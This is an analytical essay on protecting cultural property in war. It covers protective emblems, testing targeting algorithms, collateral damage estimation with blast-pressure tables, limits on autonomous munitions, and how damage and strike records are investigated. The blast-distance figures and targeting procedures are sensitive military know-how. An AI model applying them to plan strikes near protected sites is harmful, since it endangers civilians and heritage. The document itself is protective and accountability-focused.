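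Peter Stone, an archaeologist who helped compile the British list for Iraq, is now president of the Blue Shield organisation. He told RFE/RL that putting a big emblem on a museum's roof is "a fairly pointless exercise" in modern warfare, because many armed forces use their own secret no-strike lists. Some buildings with rooftop emblems were damaged in Iraq in 2003 and others were not, but nobody can tell what difference the emblems made because targeting decisions are secret. Stone still welcomes their use in Iran because they place more responsibility on an attacker.

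Software could make the emblem more useful than Stone suggests if it runs at headquarters as well as on the weapon. A program could search each day's images for new rooftop shields and compare them with the no-strike list. A shield on an unlisted building could prompt a provisional entry within hours. When Iranian officials marked 120 museums, they in effect published some of the information that foreign planners usually lack.

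A defender could mark a barracks with the Blue Shield emblem. Blue Shield International's *The 1954 Hague Convention Blue Shield Emblems of Protection* notes that the law restricts use of the emblem, and Article 17 of the Convention prohibits misuse. But RFE/RL reports that nobody has a mechanism for checking whether Iran has put the emblem on military targets, and the Blue Shield organisation does not control who uses it. If software permanently blocked strikes on every marked building, a defender could shield a military target with a painted tarpaulin. It would be better to pause the strike and have a person check the building against heritage registers and recent intelligence.

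A system should not treat a missing emblem as evidence that a building is not cultural property, because most states do not mark their cultural property. If most of the museums in the training images have the emblem on the roof, a model may learn to rely on it and classify unmarked museums as ordinary buildings. Developers should therefore include images of the same kinds of building with and without the emblem.

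### Emblems for other sensors

A painted shield is visible only in ordinary light, whereas many weapons also use heat or radar. Hinck and colleagues, most of whom work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, propose a new protective emblem that such sensors could detect. They designed it for the people and facilities that the red cross protects, but their scheme for fixed facilities would suit a museum too:

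1. The building constantly sends out a radar signal with its position and a code.
2. The weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the building.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is genuine.
4. It sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the building and waits for a reply.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the protected zone.

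The signal could also give people in the building up to 30 seconds' warning. But every weapon would need the right receivers and a link to the database, so states would have to refit or retire older weapons. If the enemy jams the link, the third step fails. Under the proposal, a person would then decide.

The scheme would do little for unlisted sites. Anyone who can install a transmitter and register it in a database can also supply the coordinates for a no-strike list, which is much cheaper. A transmitter might help protect a collection that has just moved, but it would also reveal a location that the owner may want to keep secret.

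A simpler idea from the same article may suit monuments better. Some cruise missiles compare the height of the ground below them with a stored map. Hinck and colleagues suggest building large field hospitals in the shape of a cross so that such a missile could recognise them and stop. A citadel already has a distinctive, permanent shape, so a missile could carry a height model of it without anyone building or installing anything. This would catch navigation errors near known monuments but would not find unknown ones.

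### Digital emblems

Current digital emblem projects have a different purpose. The ICRC is developing an emblem to mark certain medical and humanitarian computer systems so that attackers spare them in cyber operations, as ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) explains. The ICRC launched the project's second phase on 9 July 2026, according to Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

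Work on digital emblems includes cultural property. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) describes work with UNESCO on a digital blue shield as part of the ICRC's project. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group whose charter, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, mentions the blue shield alongside the red cross. According to the group's July 2026 draft, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), the parties to the 1954 Convention have also expressed support for a digital emblem. In December 2025 they adopted a resolution proposed by Armenia on using new technologies to document and monitor heritage in wartime, according to Armenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

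For now, though, the emblem would protect a museum's server but not its building. The working group's first standard will identify emblem bearers by their internet domain names, and the charter excludes close-range methods such as Bluetooth and QR codes. Fainchtein and colleagues define emblem bearers broadly enough to include places, so later standards could cover buildings, but their section on protective emblems in war deals only with digital services.

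The radar scheme would also violate the draft's requirement that an attacker be able to check for an emblem without the target noticing. The requirement exists because attackers will not check if doing so gives away a coming attack. In the radar scheme, the weapon signals to the building and waits for an answer. Hinck and colleagues count the early warning this gives as a benefit, since it may save lives, but an armed force trying to hit a mobile launcher next to a museum would see it as a reason not to take part. Armed forces would more readily accept a transmitter that weapons could read without sending a signal, but it would give no warning.

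### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a test or an acceptable error rate. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to conduct a legal review when it acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon system.

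Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Protective emblems appear to be absent from the training data or treated as background, so existing tests do not check for them. The article concludes that this falls short of the duty to take feasible precautions under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and customary law. That conclusion is debatable because neither the Protocol nor customary law specifies how a state must test its software, although it is hard to argue that a cheap, practical test is unfeasible.

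As a remedy, Just Security proposes a pass-or-fail test of whether a targeting algorithm refrains from recommending a strike when a protected emblem is present. It calls for the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to include this test, and for regional commanders to confirm before deployment that the system works with local conditions and aid organisations.

The article is about the red cross and related emblems, but the test would be easy to extend to the blue shield. A tester could take images that would normally lead the software to recommend a strike, add a shield to the roof, and check whether the recommendation disappears. Forbidding the software to recommend strikes on marked buildings would be stricter than the law, but a person could still propose such a building after applying the full legal test.

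Because so little cultural property bears an emblem, a second test would need to include unmarked monuments, museums and excavated sites. The system would pass if it referred them to a person. It could not reasonably be expected to do this for a modern archive building, which no image can identify, so the reviewers should record which types of property the software cannot protect. The force would then know that it needs a list of them.

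### How many trials a pass requires

A pass-or-fail test also needs a number of trials. Suppose that a force wants to be 95 percent confident that its system misses fewer than 1 percent of the marked buildings it encounters. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of a correct result in one trial would be 0.99, and the chance of *n* correct results in a row would be 0.99 to the power of *n*. The force needs enough trials to make such a lucky run unlikely, with a chance of 5 percent or less:

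0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So it takes 299 trials without a miss. Dividing three by the miss rate gives approximately the number of trials needed, which is about 3,000 for a miss rate below 0.1 percent.

Smaller tests prove much less than they seem to. Twenty trials without a miss show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 14 percent. The Abu Ghraib model missed one tell out of eight, which at the same confidence level is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 47 percent. The study was meant to guide archaeologists, who then visited the sites, so this is not a flaw in it, but such a small test would be far too little evidence for arming a munition.

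All 300 trials must involve protected buildings, because a trial on an ordinary garage does not measure how often the system misses protected ones. The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames from one flight over one museum are closer to a single trial than to 300. The result holds only for the mixture of buildings tested. If three of the 300 are libraries, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for libraries is below 63 percent. A force that wants the same assurance for mosques, museums and libraries separately needs about 900 trials.

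The test can also fail a good system. One with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, would have a 78 percent chance of missing at least one building in 299 trials. A fairer design would allow one miss in 473 trials, which gives the same assurance. But the tester has to choose the design beforehand, because adding trials after a failure until the system passes would make the stated confidence false.

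### Trials that resemble the place of use

Statistical confidence applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred clear summer photographs of Italian churches cannot show how a system will perform on Iranian shrines in dust and smoke. The trials should use the weapon's own sensor, from the angles and distances at which the weapon would approach, and both by day and by night if the force will use it at both times. They should also include buildings with damaged roofs or partly covered emblems, which are common in war but rare in most image collections.

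Old training data can also cause errors in a new war. According to an article in Just Security, the American Maven system was originally meant to find car bombs. In Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, strikes killed civilians after people had loaded water jugs into cars. The article suggests that software might have matched the loading to the old car-bomb pattern, but notes that nobody outside the armed forces can know how these targets were chosen. The mechanism is at least plausible, and a model trained where fighters often hid in ruins could likewise treat every ruin as suspicious in a country where they don't.

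People have to be part of the trials too. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work should be tested together. They point out that companies mostly test language models in controlled, static settings, which reveal little about how officers use them under pressure. So if the software flags a museum and a hurried officer dismisses the warning, the trial should be recorded as a miss. The officers should have the same amount of time as in a real operation, and should not know which targets are tests.

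The Pentagon has been cutting the staff who might help with such trials. Shoker and Dorsey report that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says that the centre developed a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate such data by 97 percent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. A trial could settle that point by comparing how many protected sites reviewers missed with and without the assistant.

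A pass also applies only to the version tested. Retraining a model to recognise a new type of vehicle can change how it classifies churches, so the force should repeat the trials after each significant update, using new images each time. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same 300 images, the result shows only that it can classify those images.

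## Estimating damage from strikes nearby

When a search finds a museum 80 metres from a target, armed forces use collateral damage estimation to work out whether the strike would damage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the American method in the same 2015 instruction that governs no-strike lists. A newer edition dates from July 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still has the same five levels of analysis. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the course material, as does a NATO centre in Britain.

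### Five levels of analysis

The analyst starts with the target's confirmed identity and outline, recent images, and the position of everything nearby. If the images are more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. Reference tables then give, for each weapon, the radius within which the risk of harm is above a set threshold.

The radius allows for error as well as the reach of the explosion. If 90 percent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aim point, and there is a 90 percent chance that the target's true position is within 8 metres of the recorded one, the combined error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

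If no civilian or protected object is inside the radius, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which usually puts more restrictions on the weapon:

1. Level 1 uses a single radius, large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory.
2. Level 2 uses a general radius for guided weapons.
3. Level 3 uses the radius of a particular warhead, sometimes with a delayed fuze.
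4. Level 4 normally requires the bomb to explode inside the target building or completely below ground, and takes account of how neighbouring buildings are constructed.
5. Level 5 estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

In the 2015 version, a strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision, when its Level 5 estimate exceeded a casualty limit in the rules of engagement. American doctrine reportedly dropped this limit in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the trade publication Defense Daily that without such a limit, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable.

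A target can also be referred to a higher commander as "sensitive" if the likely damage to civilian property or the political consequences exceed limits set for the operation. The rules of engagement could therefore require every strike near a major monument to be referred, but this requirement has to be written into them in advance.

A strike on a launcher that has just parked beside a palace wall may get only a shortened version of this analysis. A forward observer or an aircrew typically gives a spoken estimate, usually without Level 4. The Joint Chiefs require no estimate for tank guns and other direct-fire weapons, although the law on proportionality still applies to those weapons.

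### What the standard measures leave out

At Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person standing in the open in a summer uniform. At Level 4, it is 1 percent structural damage to neighbouring buildings. This measure is also mainly about people, because collapsing buildings kill those inside. A dome could lose its tiles without any structural damage.

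The gap is widest at Level 5, where analysts estimate casualties by multiplying the affected floor area, in thousands of square feet, by the number of people per thousand square feet and by a casualty factor. For example, a strike might affect half of a museum with 30,000 square feet of floor and four daytime visitors per thousand square feet. The casualty factor is 0.25 when only the outer half of the radius reaches the building, so the estimate is 15 × 4 × 0.25 = 15 casualties. At night the museum is empty, so the estimate is zero. The analyst could then rate the strike "low" and add the restriction "night attack only", although the paintings remain there at night. The commander must still weigh damage to property, which the casualty estimate does not measure.

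Analysts may disregard a building that is clearly uninhabitable, and the Joint Chiefs' examples include buildings with no roof. A ruined temple on the no-strike list should still count, but an analyst could easily leave out an unlisted one. The method already treats cemeteries as a special case, classing them as outdoor sites because fragments and debris from craters can damage them. A similar rule could cover ruins and decorated façades.

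Delayed fuzes, the usual way of reducing harm, can increase the damage to buried remains. The delay lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, which protects people and buildings above ground from fragments. On an archaeological mound, however, the crater would cut through the layers that archaeologists want to preserve.

The method also leaves out secondary explosions, because nobody can predict them consistently. This matters when the target is a rocket launcher beside a citadel, since the launcher's rockets may explode and do more damage to the citadel wall than the weapon that hits the launcher.

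### How blast weakens with distance

An explosion sends out a wave of compressed air whose peak pressure falls quickly with distance. Engineers compare explosions of different sizes by dividing the distance *R* by the cube root of the explosive's weight *W*:

*Z* = *R* / *W*^(1/3)

Two explosions produce about the same peak pressure wherever *Z* is the same. A charge eight times larger produces the same pressure at twice the distance, because the cube root of eight is two. Cutting the charge by three quarters shortens the distance by only about 37 percent, which limits how much using a smaller bomb can help.

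The US Defense Department's explosives safety regulation uses this rule to set how far ammunition stores must be from other buildings. The distances below were calculated with its scaling factors for two charges, given as their TNT equivalent and assumed to explode on open ground. Normal air pressure is about 101 kilopascals (kPa).

| Peak pressure above normal | Distance for 100 kg | Distance for 800 kg | Expected damage to an ordinary building |
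|---|---|---|---|
| 83 kPa | 17 m | 33 m | Close to total destruction |
| 24 kPa | 33 m | 66 m | Half or more of replacement cost |
| 16 kPa | 44 m | 88 m | About 20% of replacement cost |
| 8 kPa | 74 m | 147 m | About 5% of replacement cost |

The damage in the last row, 5 percent of the cost, might be windows and ceilings that a contractor can replace in a modern office, but in a palace it might be the stained glass and the wall paintings.

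Window glass typically begins to break at around 1 kPa, far below any value in the table. The regulation's bystander distance for planned detonations corresponds to about 0.45 kPa, the pressure roughly 600 metres from a 100-kilogram charge. A strike can therefore break old glass several streets away from any wall it might damage.

A thick masonry wall survives partly because it is heavy. The pressure from a 100-kilogram charge at 74 metres lasts only a few hundredths of a second, which is too short to move the wall far. A window pane is light and brittle, so it bends and breaks almost at once. Wall paintings are usually on thin plaster, which can crack or come loose when the wall flexes slightly, especially where damp or age has weakened the bond. Tiles and mirror-work fail in a similar way. Once the windows break, the blast also enters the room, and the suction that follows it pulls at loose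 surfaces. This is consistent with the damage to the Iranian palaces, where mirror-work and glass broke but the walls stayed standing.

Human Rights Watch documented the same pattern in Kharkiv. After an attack in March 2022, some outer walls of the Palace of Labor, an early twentieth-century apartment building, survived because they were made of sturdier masonry, but plaster walls and ceilings inside crumbled. At the city's art museum, broken windows made it impossible to keep the right temperature and humidity for the collection, so a painting that the blast did not touch could still deteriorate over the following weeks.

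Cube-root scaling can underestimate the pressure in a historic town, where narrow streets can channel the blast and walls can reflect it. At the same peak pressure, a larger charge also pushes for longer, which is worse for heavy walls. The table cannot predict the effect of ground shaking from underground explosions. Had the 700 tonnes of explosives near Beaufort Castle gone off on open ground 800 metres away, the pressure at the castle would have been a little over 16 kPa, but the charges were meant to destroy tunnels, so ground shaking was probably the greater danger.

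### Weighing a monument against a military advantage

Even a perfect prediction of the damage would not show whether it was excessive. The law requires weighing the expected damage against the anticipated military advantage, but no agreed scale exists for the value of an irreplaceable building. Jux and Parker, a targeting consultant and an officer in Britain's cultural property unit, call proportionality one of the "most subjective and unclear criteria" to prove in law.

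One response is to have software assign points to cultural property and military targets and compare the totals. A provincial museum might count for 50 points and a rocket launcher for 10. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to this kind of calculation and push aside the commander's legal and ethical judgement. These weights would also justify destroying the museum to hit six launchers, even if the attacker could destroy the launchers one by one elsewhere.

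Supporters of weights can reply that commanders already make such trade-offs, and that written numbers make them consistent and open to criticism. That is a good reason to use scores for sorting cases, where a high score could send a strike to a more senior officer or require a search for another weapon. It doesn't justify using the total to authorise a strike, because the total looks precise but depends on values someone chose, the 50 and the 10.

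A force that uses a fixed buffer distance does not have to rank monuments. It might require special approval for any strike within 100 metres of a listed site, a rule that aircrews could remember and software could apply instantly. But the protection this gives depends heavily on the size of the bomb. At 100 metres, a 100-kilogram charge would cause less than 5 percent damage to an ordinary building, while an 800-kilogram charge would cause somewhat under 20 percent.

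The buffer distance is easy to correct by basing it on the explosive charge and the most fragile part of the site. A buffer still cannot determine whether a strike is proportionate, since a strike outside it may be excessive and one inside it may be lawful.

The third response is to leave the judgement to a commander advised by heritage experts. Jux and Parker report that such experts can already take part in the NATO boards that examine proposed targets. An expert can provide information that no bomb table contains, for example that a palace's outer wall is a modern reconstruction but the paintings behind it are the only ones of their period.

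Expert advice takes time, and experts are scarce. Two commanders may also reach opposite decisions from the same advice. Jux and Parker put human life above property, which settles some cases but doesn't determine how much extra danger soldiers should accept to save a building.

Experts can do most of their work before a war, though. For each important site, they could record which parts are irreplaceable, which are fragile, and how much blast or shaking they can probably withstand. Software could turn those limits into minimum distances for each weapon, and the commander would have the experts' reasons even without time to call them. This combination is better than any of the three responses alone. Commanders would have an estimate of the likely damage, but in hard cases they would still disagree about the value of the paintings and the urgency of the strike.

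### Whether AI predicts damage better

In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon describes AI tools that combine data on population, infrastructure and possible impacts to project a strike's direct and indirect effects. Her main example is an electrical substation that serves both the army and the public. A model of the grid could estimate how long a power cut would last and which hospitals and pumping stations would lose power, while analysts using traditional methods might conclude only that a cut is likely.

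The same approach could help with heritage. A strike on a substation that shuts down an archive's climate control for three weeks may damage the archive from kilometres away, which current radius-based methods would miss. Models might also estimate blast in narrow streets more accurately than a simple circle does.

Geairon acknowledges that the military uses and technical settings of these tools are largely undocumented, and supports her case by comparison with civilian models for power grids and disaster planning. Those models show that the task is feasible in peacetime, when engineers have good data on the network. In war, residents improvise repairs and find other routes, which the data may not include. Geairon warns that the resulting figures can create an illusion of control. None of the published work she describes compares a military model's predictions with the damage that followed.

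Even the existing method has an uncertain record. Analysts quoted by Defense Daily argued that recalibrating it could correct any systematic overestimates or underestimates of damage. The Pentagon replied that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. The Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, which a better blast model would not prevent.

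To test a model on heritage, researchers would need to know which weapon was used in each of many past strikes, exactly where it hit and what damage was predicted, and they would need surveys of the building before and after. Armed forces have the strike data, and conservators have the surveys. Unless both groups share their records, a model may learn to predict collapsed walls, which are visible from above, but not the loss of paintings inside.

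### When nobody knows where the weapon will strike

All these estimates start from an aim point and a time, and the user of an autonomous weapon knows neither when activating it. The ICRC points out that this affects both the expected damage and the military advantage it is weighed against. The damage depends on what is near the target when the weapon strikes, and the advantage depends on what the enemy is doing then. For example, a launcher about to fire on a town is a far more valuable target than the same launcher an hour later, when it is empty.

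The estimate therefore has to cover a strike in the worst place the weapon could reach. The damage and military advantage of several strikes may be weighed together only if the strikes are parts of one attack. The ICRC's example is a group of loitering munitions sent against the radars of a single air-defence system. If a munition searches a town for any military vehicle, the advantage of each strike has to justify the damage from that strike alone.

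The Joint Chiefs' method for moving targets suggests a way to estimate the damage. Analysts can draw a circle around each building they want to protect, instead of around a target whose position will change. If the target will be outside all the circles when the weapon explodes, the estimated damage to the buildings is low. An autonomous weapon could store the same circles and strike only targets outside them.

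How much of a town remains open to strikes depends on what the no-strike circles around its monuments are meant to protect. Suppose a munition with the equivalent of 2 kilograms of TNT and a position error of 10 metres is searching an old town of 36 hectares with 20 small monuments. Keeping blast on the monuments below 8 kPa requires circles with a radius of about 30 metres, which together cover at most 6 hectares. Protecting fragile glass by keeping the pressure below 0.45 kPa requires a radius of about 175 metres, and 20 circles of that size could cover almost the whole town. Planners would also have to allow for fragments, which can chip tiles well beyond the smaller circles.

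The ICRC calls for limits on area, duration and number of strikes but gives no figures. For a historic town, workable limits might be:

- **Area:** a few named streets that an analyst has surveyed, minus the circles around protected buildings.
- **Duration:** about ten minutes, with an operator watching and able to stop the attack. After that, the user should make a new estimate.
- **Number of strikes:** one, followed by a new decision. If each strike has a 5 percent chance of bringing down a particular wall painting, ten strikes have a 40 percent chance, and more if the earlier ones loosen the plaster.

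The user should also fix the warhead in advance, since the circles are valid only for that size of charge or a smaller one.

These limits are looser than the ICRC's proposal, which would keep autonomous weapons out of inhabited towns, but they would still exclude the weapons from some places. In the centre of Odesa, for example, even 30-metre circles would leave little or no space between protected buildings, so a person would have to choose each target there and estimate the damage from striking it.

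## Establishing what was hit and why

After a strike near a monument, investigators have to find out what happened to the building and why the attacker struck there. Satellite images, photographs and site visits can show the damage, sometimes within days, but they rarely show the reason for the strike. Most of the evidence about that is in the attacker's records.

### From a report of damage to a confirmed case

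UNESCO cross-checks reports of damage against several credible sources, according to Ukrinform's *UNESCO* (2023). It also sends a list of possibly damaged sites to UNOSAT, the UN Satellite Centre, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Satellite Analysis Tracks Ukraine Cultural Damage*. *Conflict monitoring with VIIRS Nightfire* describes how UNOSAT's analysts visually compare detailed images from before and after the event and mark the damaged buildings by hand. UNESCO and UNOSAT's *UNESCO-United Nations Satellite Centre Partnership for Heritage Monitoring* reports more than 800 such analyses over three years, covering more than 4,000 heritage sites.

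The Cultural Heritage Monitoring Lab, a partnership between the Virginia Museum of Natural History and the Smithsonian, searches for damage itself as well as following up reports. Harrell, Koropeckyj and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts to Cultural Heritage in Ukraine*, describe its procedure:

1. About every 48 hours, the lab overlays NASA's satellite data on fires on a map of more than 28,000 Ukrainian heritage sites.
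2. A site that overlaps with a fire becomes a "potential impact". Unconfirmed news and social media reports become "leads", which analysts place on the map.
3. Analysts examine detailed satellite images of each of these sites.
4. They confirm damage only if further, independent evidence supports it. This is usually damage that they can see in the image.

The lab can confirm a case within 72 hours, and had confirmed 309 by the end of January 2023. Harrell and colleagues call this count a minimum. The method favours large buildings over small memorials, and damage that is not visible from above usually stays unconfirmed.

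### How far to trust a damage map

Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, compared the damage labels that people assigned to 15,814 buildings from satellite images with those assigned from drone images. The buildings were in the paths of three American hurricanes, and both sets of labels used the same damage scale. The labels differed for 29 percent of the buildings, and the satellite labels understated damage by at least 20 percent compared with the drone labels.

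Without ground inspections, the study could not measure either source's error rate. But at least one label must be wrong whenever the two differ, so the two error rates must add up to at least 29 percent, and at least one source must have been wrong about 14.5 percent of the buildings or more. Drone images are much sharper than satellite images, at 2 to 5 centimetres per pixel against 30 to 80, but labels based on them can also be wrong. After Hurricane Laura, officials relied on incorrect labels from drone images and demolished houses that their owners could have repaired.

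Automated damage maps can also be less accurate in cities the model wasn't trained on, and they can disagree with each other. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) tested a model for detecting war damage in Syria. When the model was trained and tested on the same cities, it had a 90 percent chance of ranking a damaged place above an undamaged one. When it was trained only on Aleppo, this fell to 70 percent in other Syrian cities. *HASTE* (2026) reports that two automated maps of earthquake damage in Turkey had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

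None of these tests involved heritage sites, for which few error rates have been published. *Archaeological Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Al Kassem, Hopper and colleagues, 2025) reports "significant discrepancies" in a study that documented 196 archaeological sites in southern Syria from satellite images and visited 28 of them. *Satellite imagery-based monitoring of archaeological site damage in the Syrian civil war* (Casana and Laugier, 2017) reports that untrained observers often mistook orchards, haystacks and cemeteries for looters' holes, so senior staff checked every assessment.

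### What images from above leave out

A satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels cannot show a two-centimetre crack, and no image of a roof shows the paintings underneath. If a blast breaks a palace's mirror-work but leaves the roof in place, the before and after images may look identical. *Remote Sensing-Based Analysis of Archaeological Site Damage in Syria* (2026), which re-examined about 200 sites, therefore left out individual buildings whose condition could not be judged reliably from above.

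Finding no damage is much weaker evidence than finding some. Casana and Laugier's label "none" meant only that they could see no looting, and they used a separate label, "not visible", where clouds, plants or new buildings hid the ground. Traces can also disappear. Severe looting at Tell Cheura in 2013 was almost invisible in images from the following year.

EAMENA could not verify the exact coordinates of every site in Gaza City's crowded old centre, and warns that it may have assessed the wrong building in some cases. It also could not tell how digging or demolishing tunnels had affected underground remains. The number of sites counted as destroyed also depends on how the term is defined. EAMENA rated 281 of the 524 sites "very bad" but only 36 "destroyed", because foundations and fragments may survive under a flattened building.

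### Photographs, weapon fragments and site visits

Photographs and videos can fill some of these gaps if an investigator can establish where and when they were taken. The investigator finds the place by matching a minaret, a ridge or a row of windows with older pictures and satellite images, and can use shadows to estimate the time. If a 20-metre minaret casts a 20-metre shadow on level ground, the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon. On a known date, the sun is at that height at most twice, and the direction of the shadow distinguishes morning from afternoon. *The Role of Open-Source Intelligence in Protecting Cultural Heritage During Armed Conflict* warns that relying on public material alone invites errors of judgement and technique, so analysts normally confirm such material by other means.

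Weapon fragments can reveal the weapon's type, through part numbers or pieces of the engine, and sometimes who fired it, as Tomahawk fragments did in Minab. But they do not show what the attacker was aiming at. They also lose much of their value as evidence once they are moved, so investigators should photograph them where they lie.

Only people on the ground can examine interiors, façades and collections. In January 2026 UNESCO was carrying out a technical assessment of the Kyiv Pechersk Lavra and the Odesa Astronomical Observatory, according to prm.ua's *UNESCO assesses damage to cultural sites in Kyiv and Odessa* (2026). Inspectors also need a common method, or they will rate the same damage differently, some as "moderate" and others as "severe". ICCROM, an intergovernmental body for conservation, held a workshop with UNESCO in October 2023 to harmonise the methods used in Ukraine, and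 25 heritage professionals then trained in visual inspection.

Site visits can both correct and add to what satellite images show. In northern Iraq, archaeologists could not explain some features in satellite images of Nineveh. The team used a drone, an inspection and testimony from local heritage officials to identify the features as underground silos, according to Cosmos.

An occupying army can prevent on-site inspection by refusing access. At Beaufort Castle, for example, nobody could look for cracks in the vaults after the July explosion. Investigators can still estimate the size of an explosion from seismic records and photograph the walls from a distance, but they should record the castle's interior as "not assessed". Recording it as undamaged would reward the army for refusing access. Delay also destroys evidence, because rain gets in through broken roofs and soldiers or residents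 clear the rubble.

### Whether patterns of damage can show intent

Researchers have tried to infer intent by comparing damage across many buildings. *Identification of Deliberate Building Targeting During Ukraine War* (Aronson, Cil and colleagues, 2024) used daily satellite images to follow 61,543 large buildings in 140 cities in Donetsk for a year. Software detected serious damage to 5,088 of them. The team then compared types of building, allowing for size, nearby damage, and distance from main roads and the city centre. Cultural buildings, such as museums, libraries and theatres, had about a 20 percent chance of damage over the year, compared with 13 to 14 percent for other buildings.

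Aronson and colleagues conclude that combatants probably targeted cultural buildings deliberately. The team found evidence of this only in cities that both sides were fighting for, and found none for religious buildings. The researchers therefore suspect a military motive more than hostility to Ukrainian culture, since a theatre with thick walls makes a good shelter or firing position.

The evidence for a pattern is reasonable, but the numbers are small. The rates imply that about 21 of the 102 cultural buildings in the sample were damaged, when 13 or 14 would have been normal. The images had pixels of about three metres and showed only large-scale damage. The analysis accounted for a building's floor plan but not its height, and stray shells may hit tall buildings more often. Aronson and colleagues say that their method cannot identify the attacker or establish whether anyone targeted a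 particular building. A deliberate attack on a theatre could also have been lawful if soldiers were firing from it.

Images can sometimes support or undermine a claim of military use at a single site. The University of Virginia's *UVA Researchers Document Russian Destruction of Ukrainian Archaeological Sites* reports that researchers found what they describe as Russian trenches and fortifications on and around ancient burial mounds in Ukraine. But images cannot show what an attacker believed when ordering a strike.

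### The records a targeting system would have to keep

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for systems whose outputs people can trace and explain, and for common practices on auditing and review after an attack. For a strike that might involve cultural property, a force would need at least these records:

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
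|---|---|
| Software and model version | Whether the same program repeats the mistake when given the same data |
| Data sources and their dates | Whether the evidence about the target was out of date |
| Result of the no-strike check, with the date of the list and the search distance | Whether the search could have found the site |
| Alerts, with the times they appeared | What the staff had a chance to know |
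| Time the reviewer spent, and files opened | Whether the reviewer looked at the evidence |
| Overrides, with the officer's name, rank and reason | Who dismissed a warning, and on what grounds |
| Sensor data at the moment of the strike | What the weapon detected, and where |

Some of these entries would settle disputes, such as the one over whether Israeli officers spent only about 20 seconds on some targets. A log of when each reviewer opened and closed a file would show how long the review took, but not how careful it was.

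Developers have to build this logging in from the start, because nobody can recover an alert or a sensor image that the system never saved. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch government set up, argues more generally for including legal compliance at the earliest stage of development. Even with these logs, an investigator may establish that the software classified a dome as a radar without learning why.

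### Tracing a strike on a shrine

Suppose that a force is hunting a truck-mounted radar near a village. On 12 May its munition destroys a small shrine with a metal dome. The shrine had joined the force's main no-strike list on 20 April. A satellite image taken the next day shows only a collapsed dome, which fits at least three explanations. The record would be different in each case:

| Entry | Stale list | Recognition error | Deliberate override |
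|---|---|---|---|
| Planned target | Radar in the shrine's courtyard | Radar 400 metres from the shrine | Radar in the shrine's courtyard |
| Date of the list used | 2 April | 12 May | 12 May |
| Result of the check | No match | No match within 100 metres | Match; strike blocked at 13:52 |
| Override | None | None | Officer lifts the block at 13:55 |
| Sensor data at the strike | Radar in the courtyard | Dome, with the label "radar" | Radar in the courtyard |

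The date of the list shows that the first failure was the planners' use of an outdated copy. It was 40 days old, and the shrine had been on the main list for 22 days. Investigators also need the history of the main list. If the shrine had never been on it, the main list itself would have been incomplete, and updating the copy would not have helped.

In the recognition-error case, the list was current and the planned target was far enough from the shrine. The sensor data show that the munition selected the dome by itself. Investigators can run the saved image through the same version of the model, and if it again labels the dome as a radar, they have found the fault. If it doesn't, they should look for another cause, such as a difference between the saved image and what the sensor received. If the munition had stored the shrine's outline on board, that would have prevented this strike.

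The override is the easiest to find, because the system recognised the shrine and a named officer lifted the block three minutes later. This proves that the officer had been warned, but not that the officer wanted to destroy the shrine or acted unlawfully. The radar may have been guiding missiles at aircraft at the time. The officer's stated reason and any record of the alternatives considered would matter more than the override itself.

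Real cases may combine these failures. A log covers only its own system. In the Minab case, a perfect log of the targeting software would have shown an old record but not the analyst's correction, which was in a separate tool. Investigators would also have to search other databases, e-mails and radio traffic, and interview the people involved.

### Who could see the records

Military investigators have the best access, since they can read classified files and question the officers. But they work for the institution they are investigating, and outsiders may never see the evidence. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department's inspector general cited confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. According to Just Security, the inspector general refused to disclose the methods and sources, and the report stayed classified. The public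 learned of a human error but could not check whether software had contributed.

A parliament can summon commanders and attach conditions to their budget. Its members may also be able to read classified findings, although they cannot repeat them in public. These powers work only if the majority uses them and the military responds. Members of Congress were still demanding the Minab findings in July 2026, more than four months after the strike.

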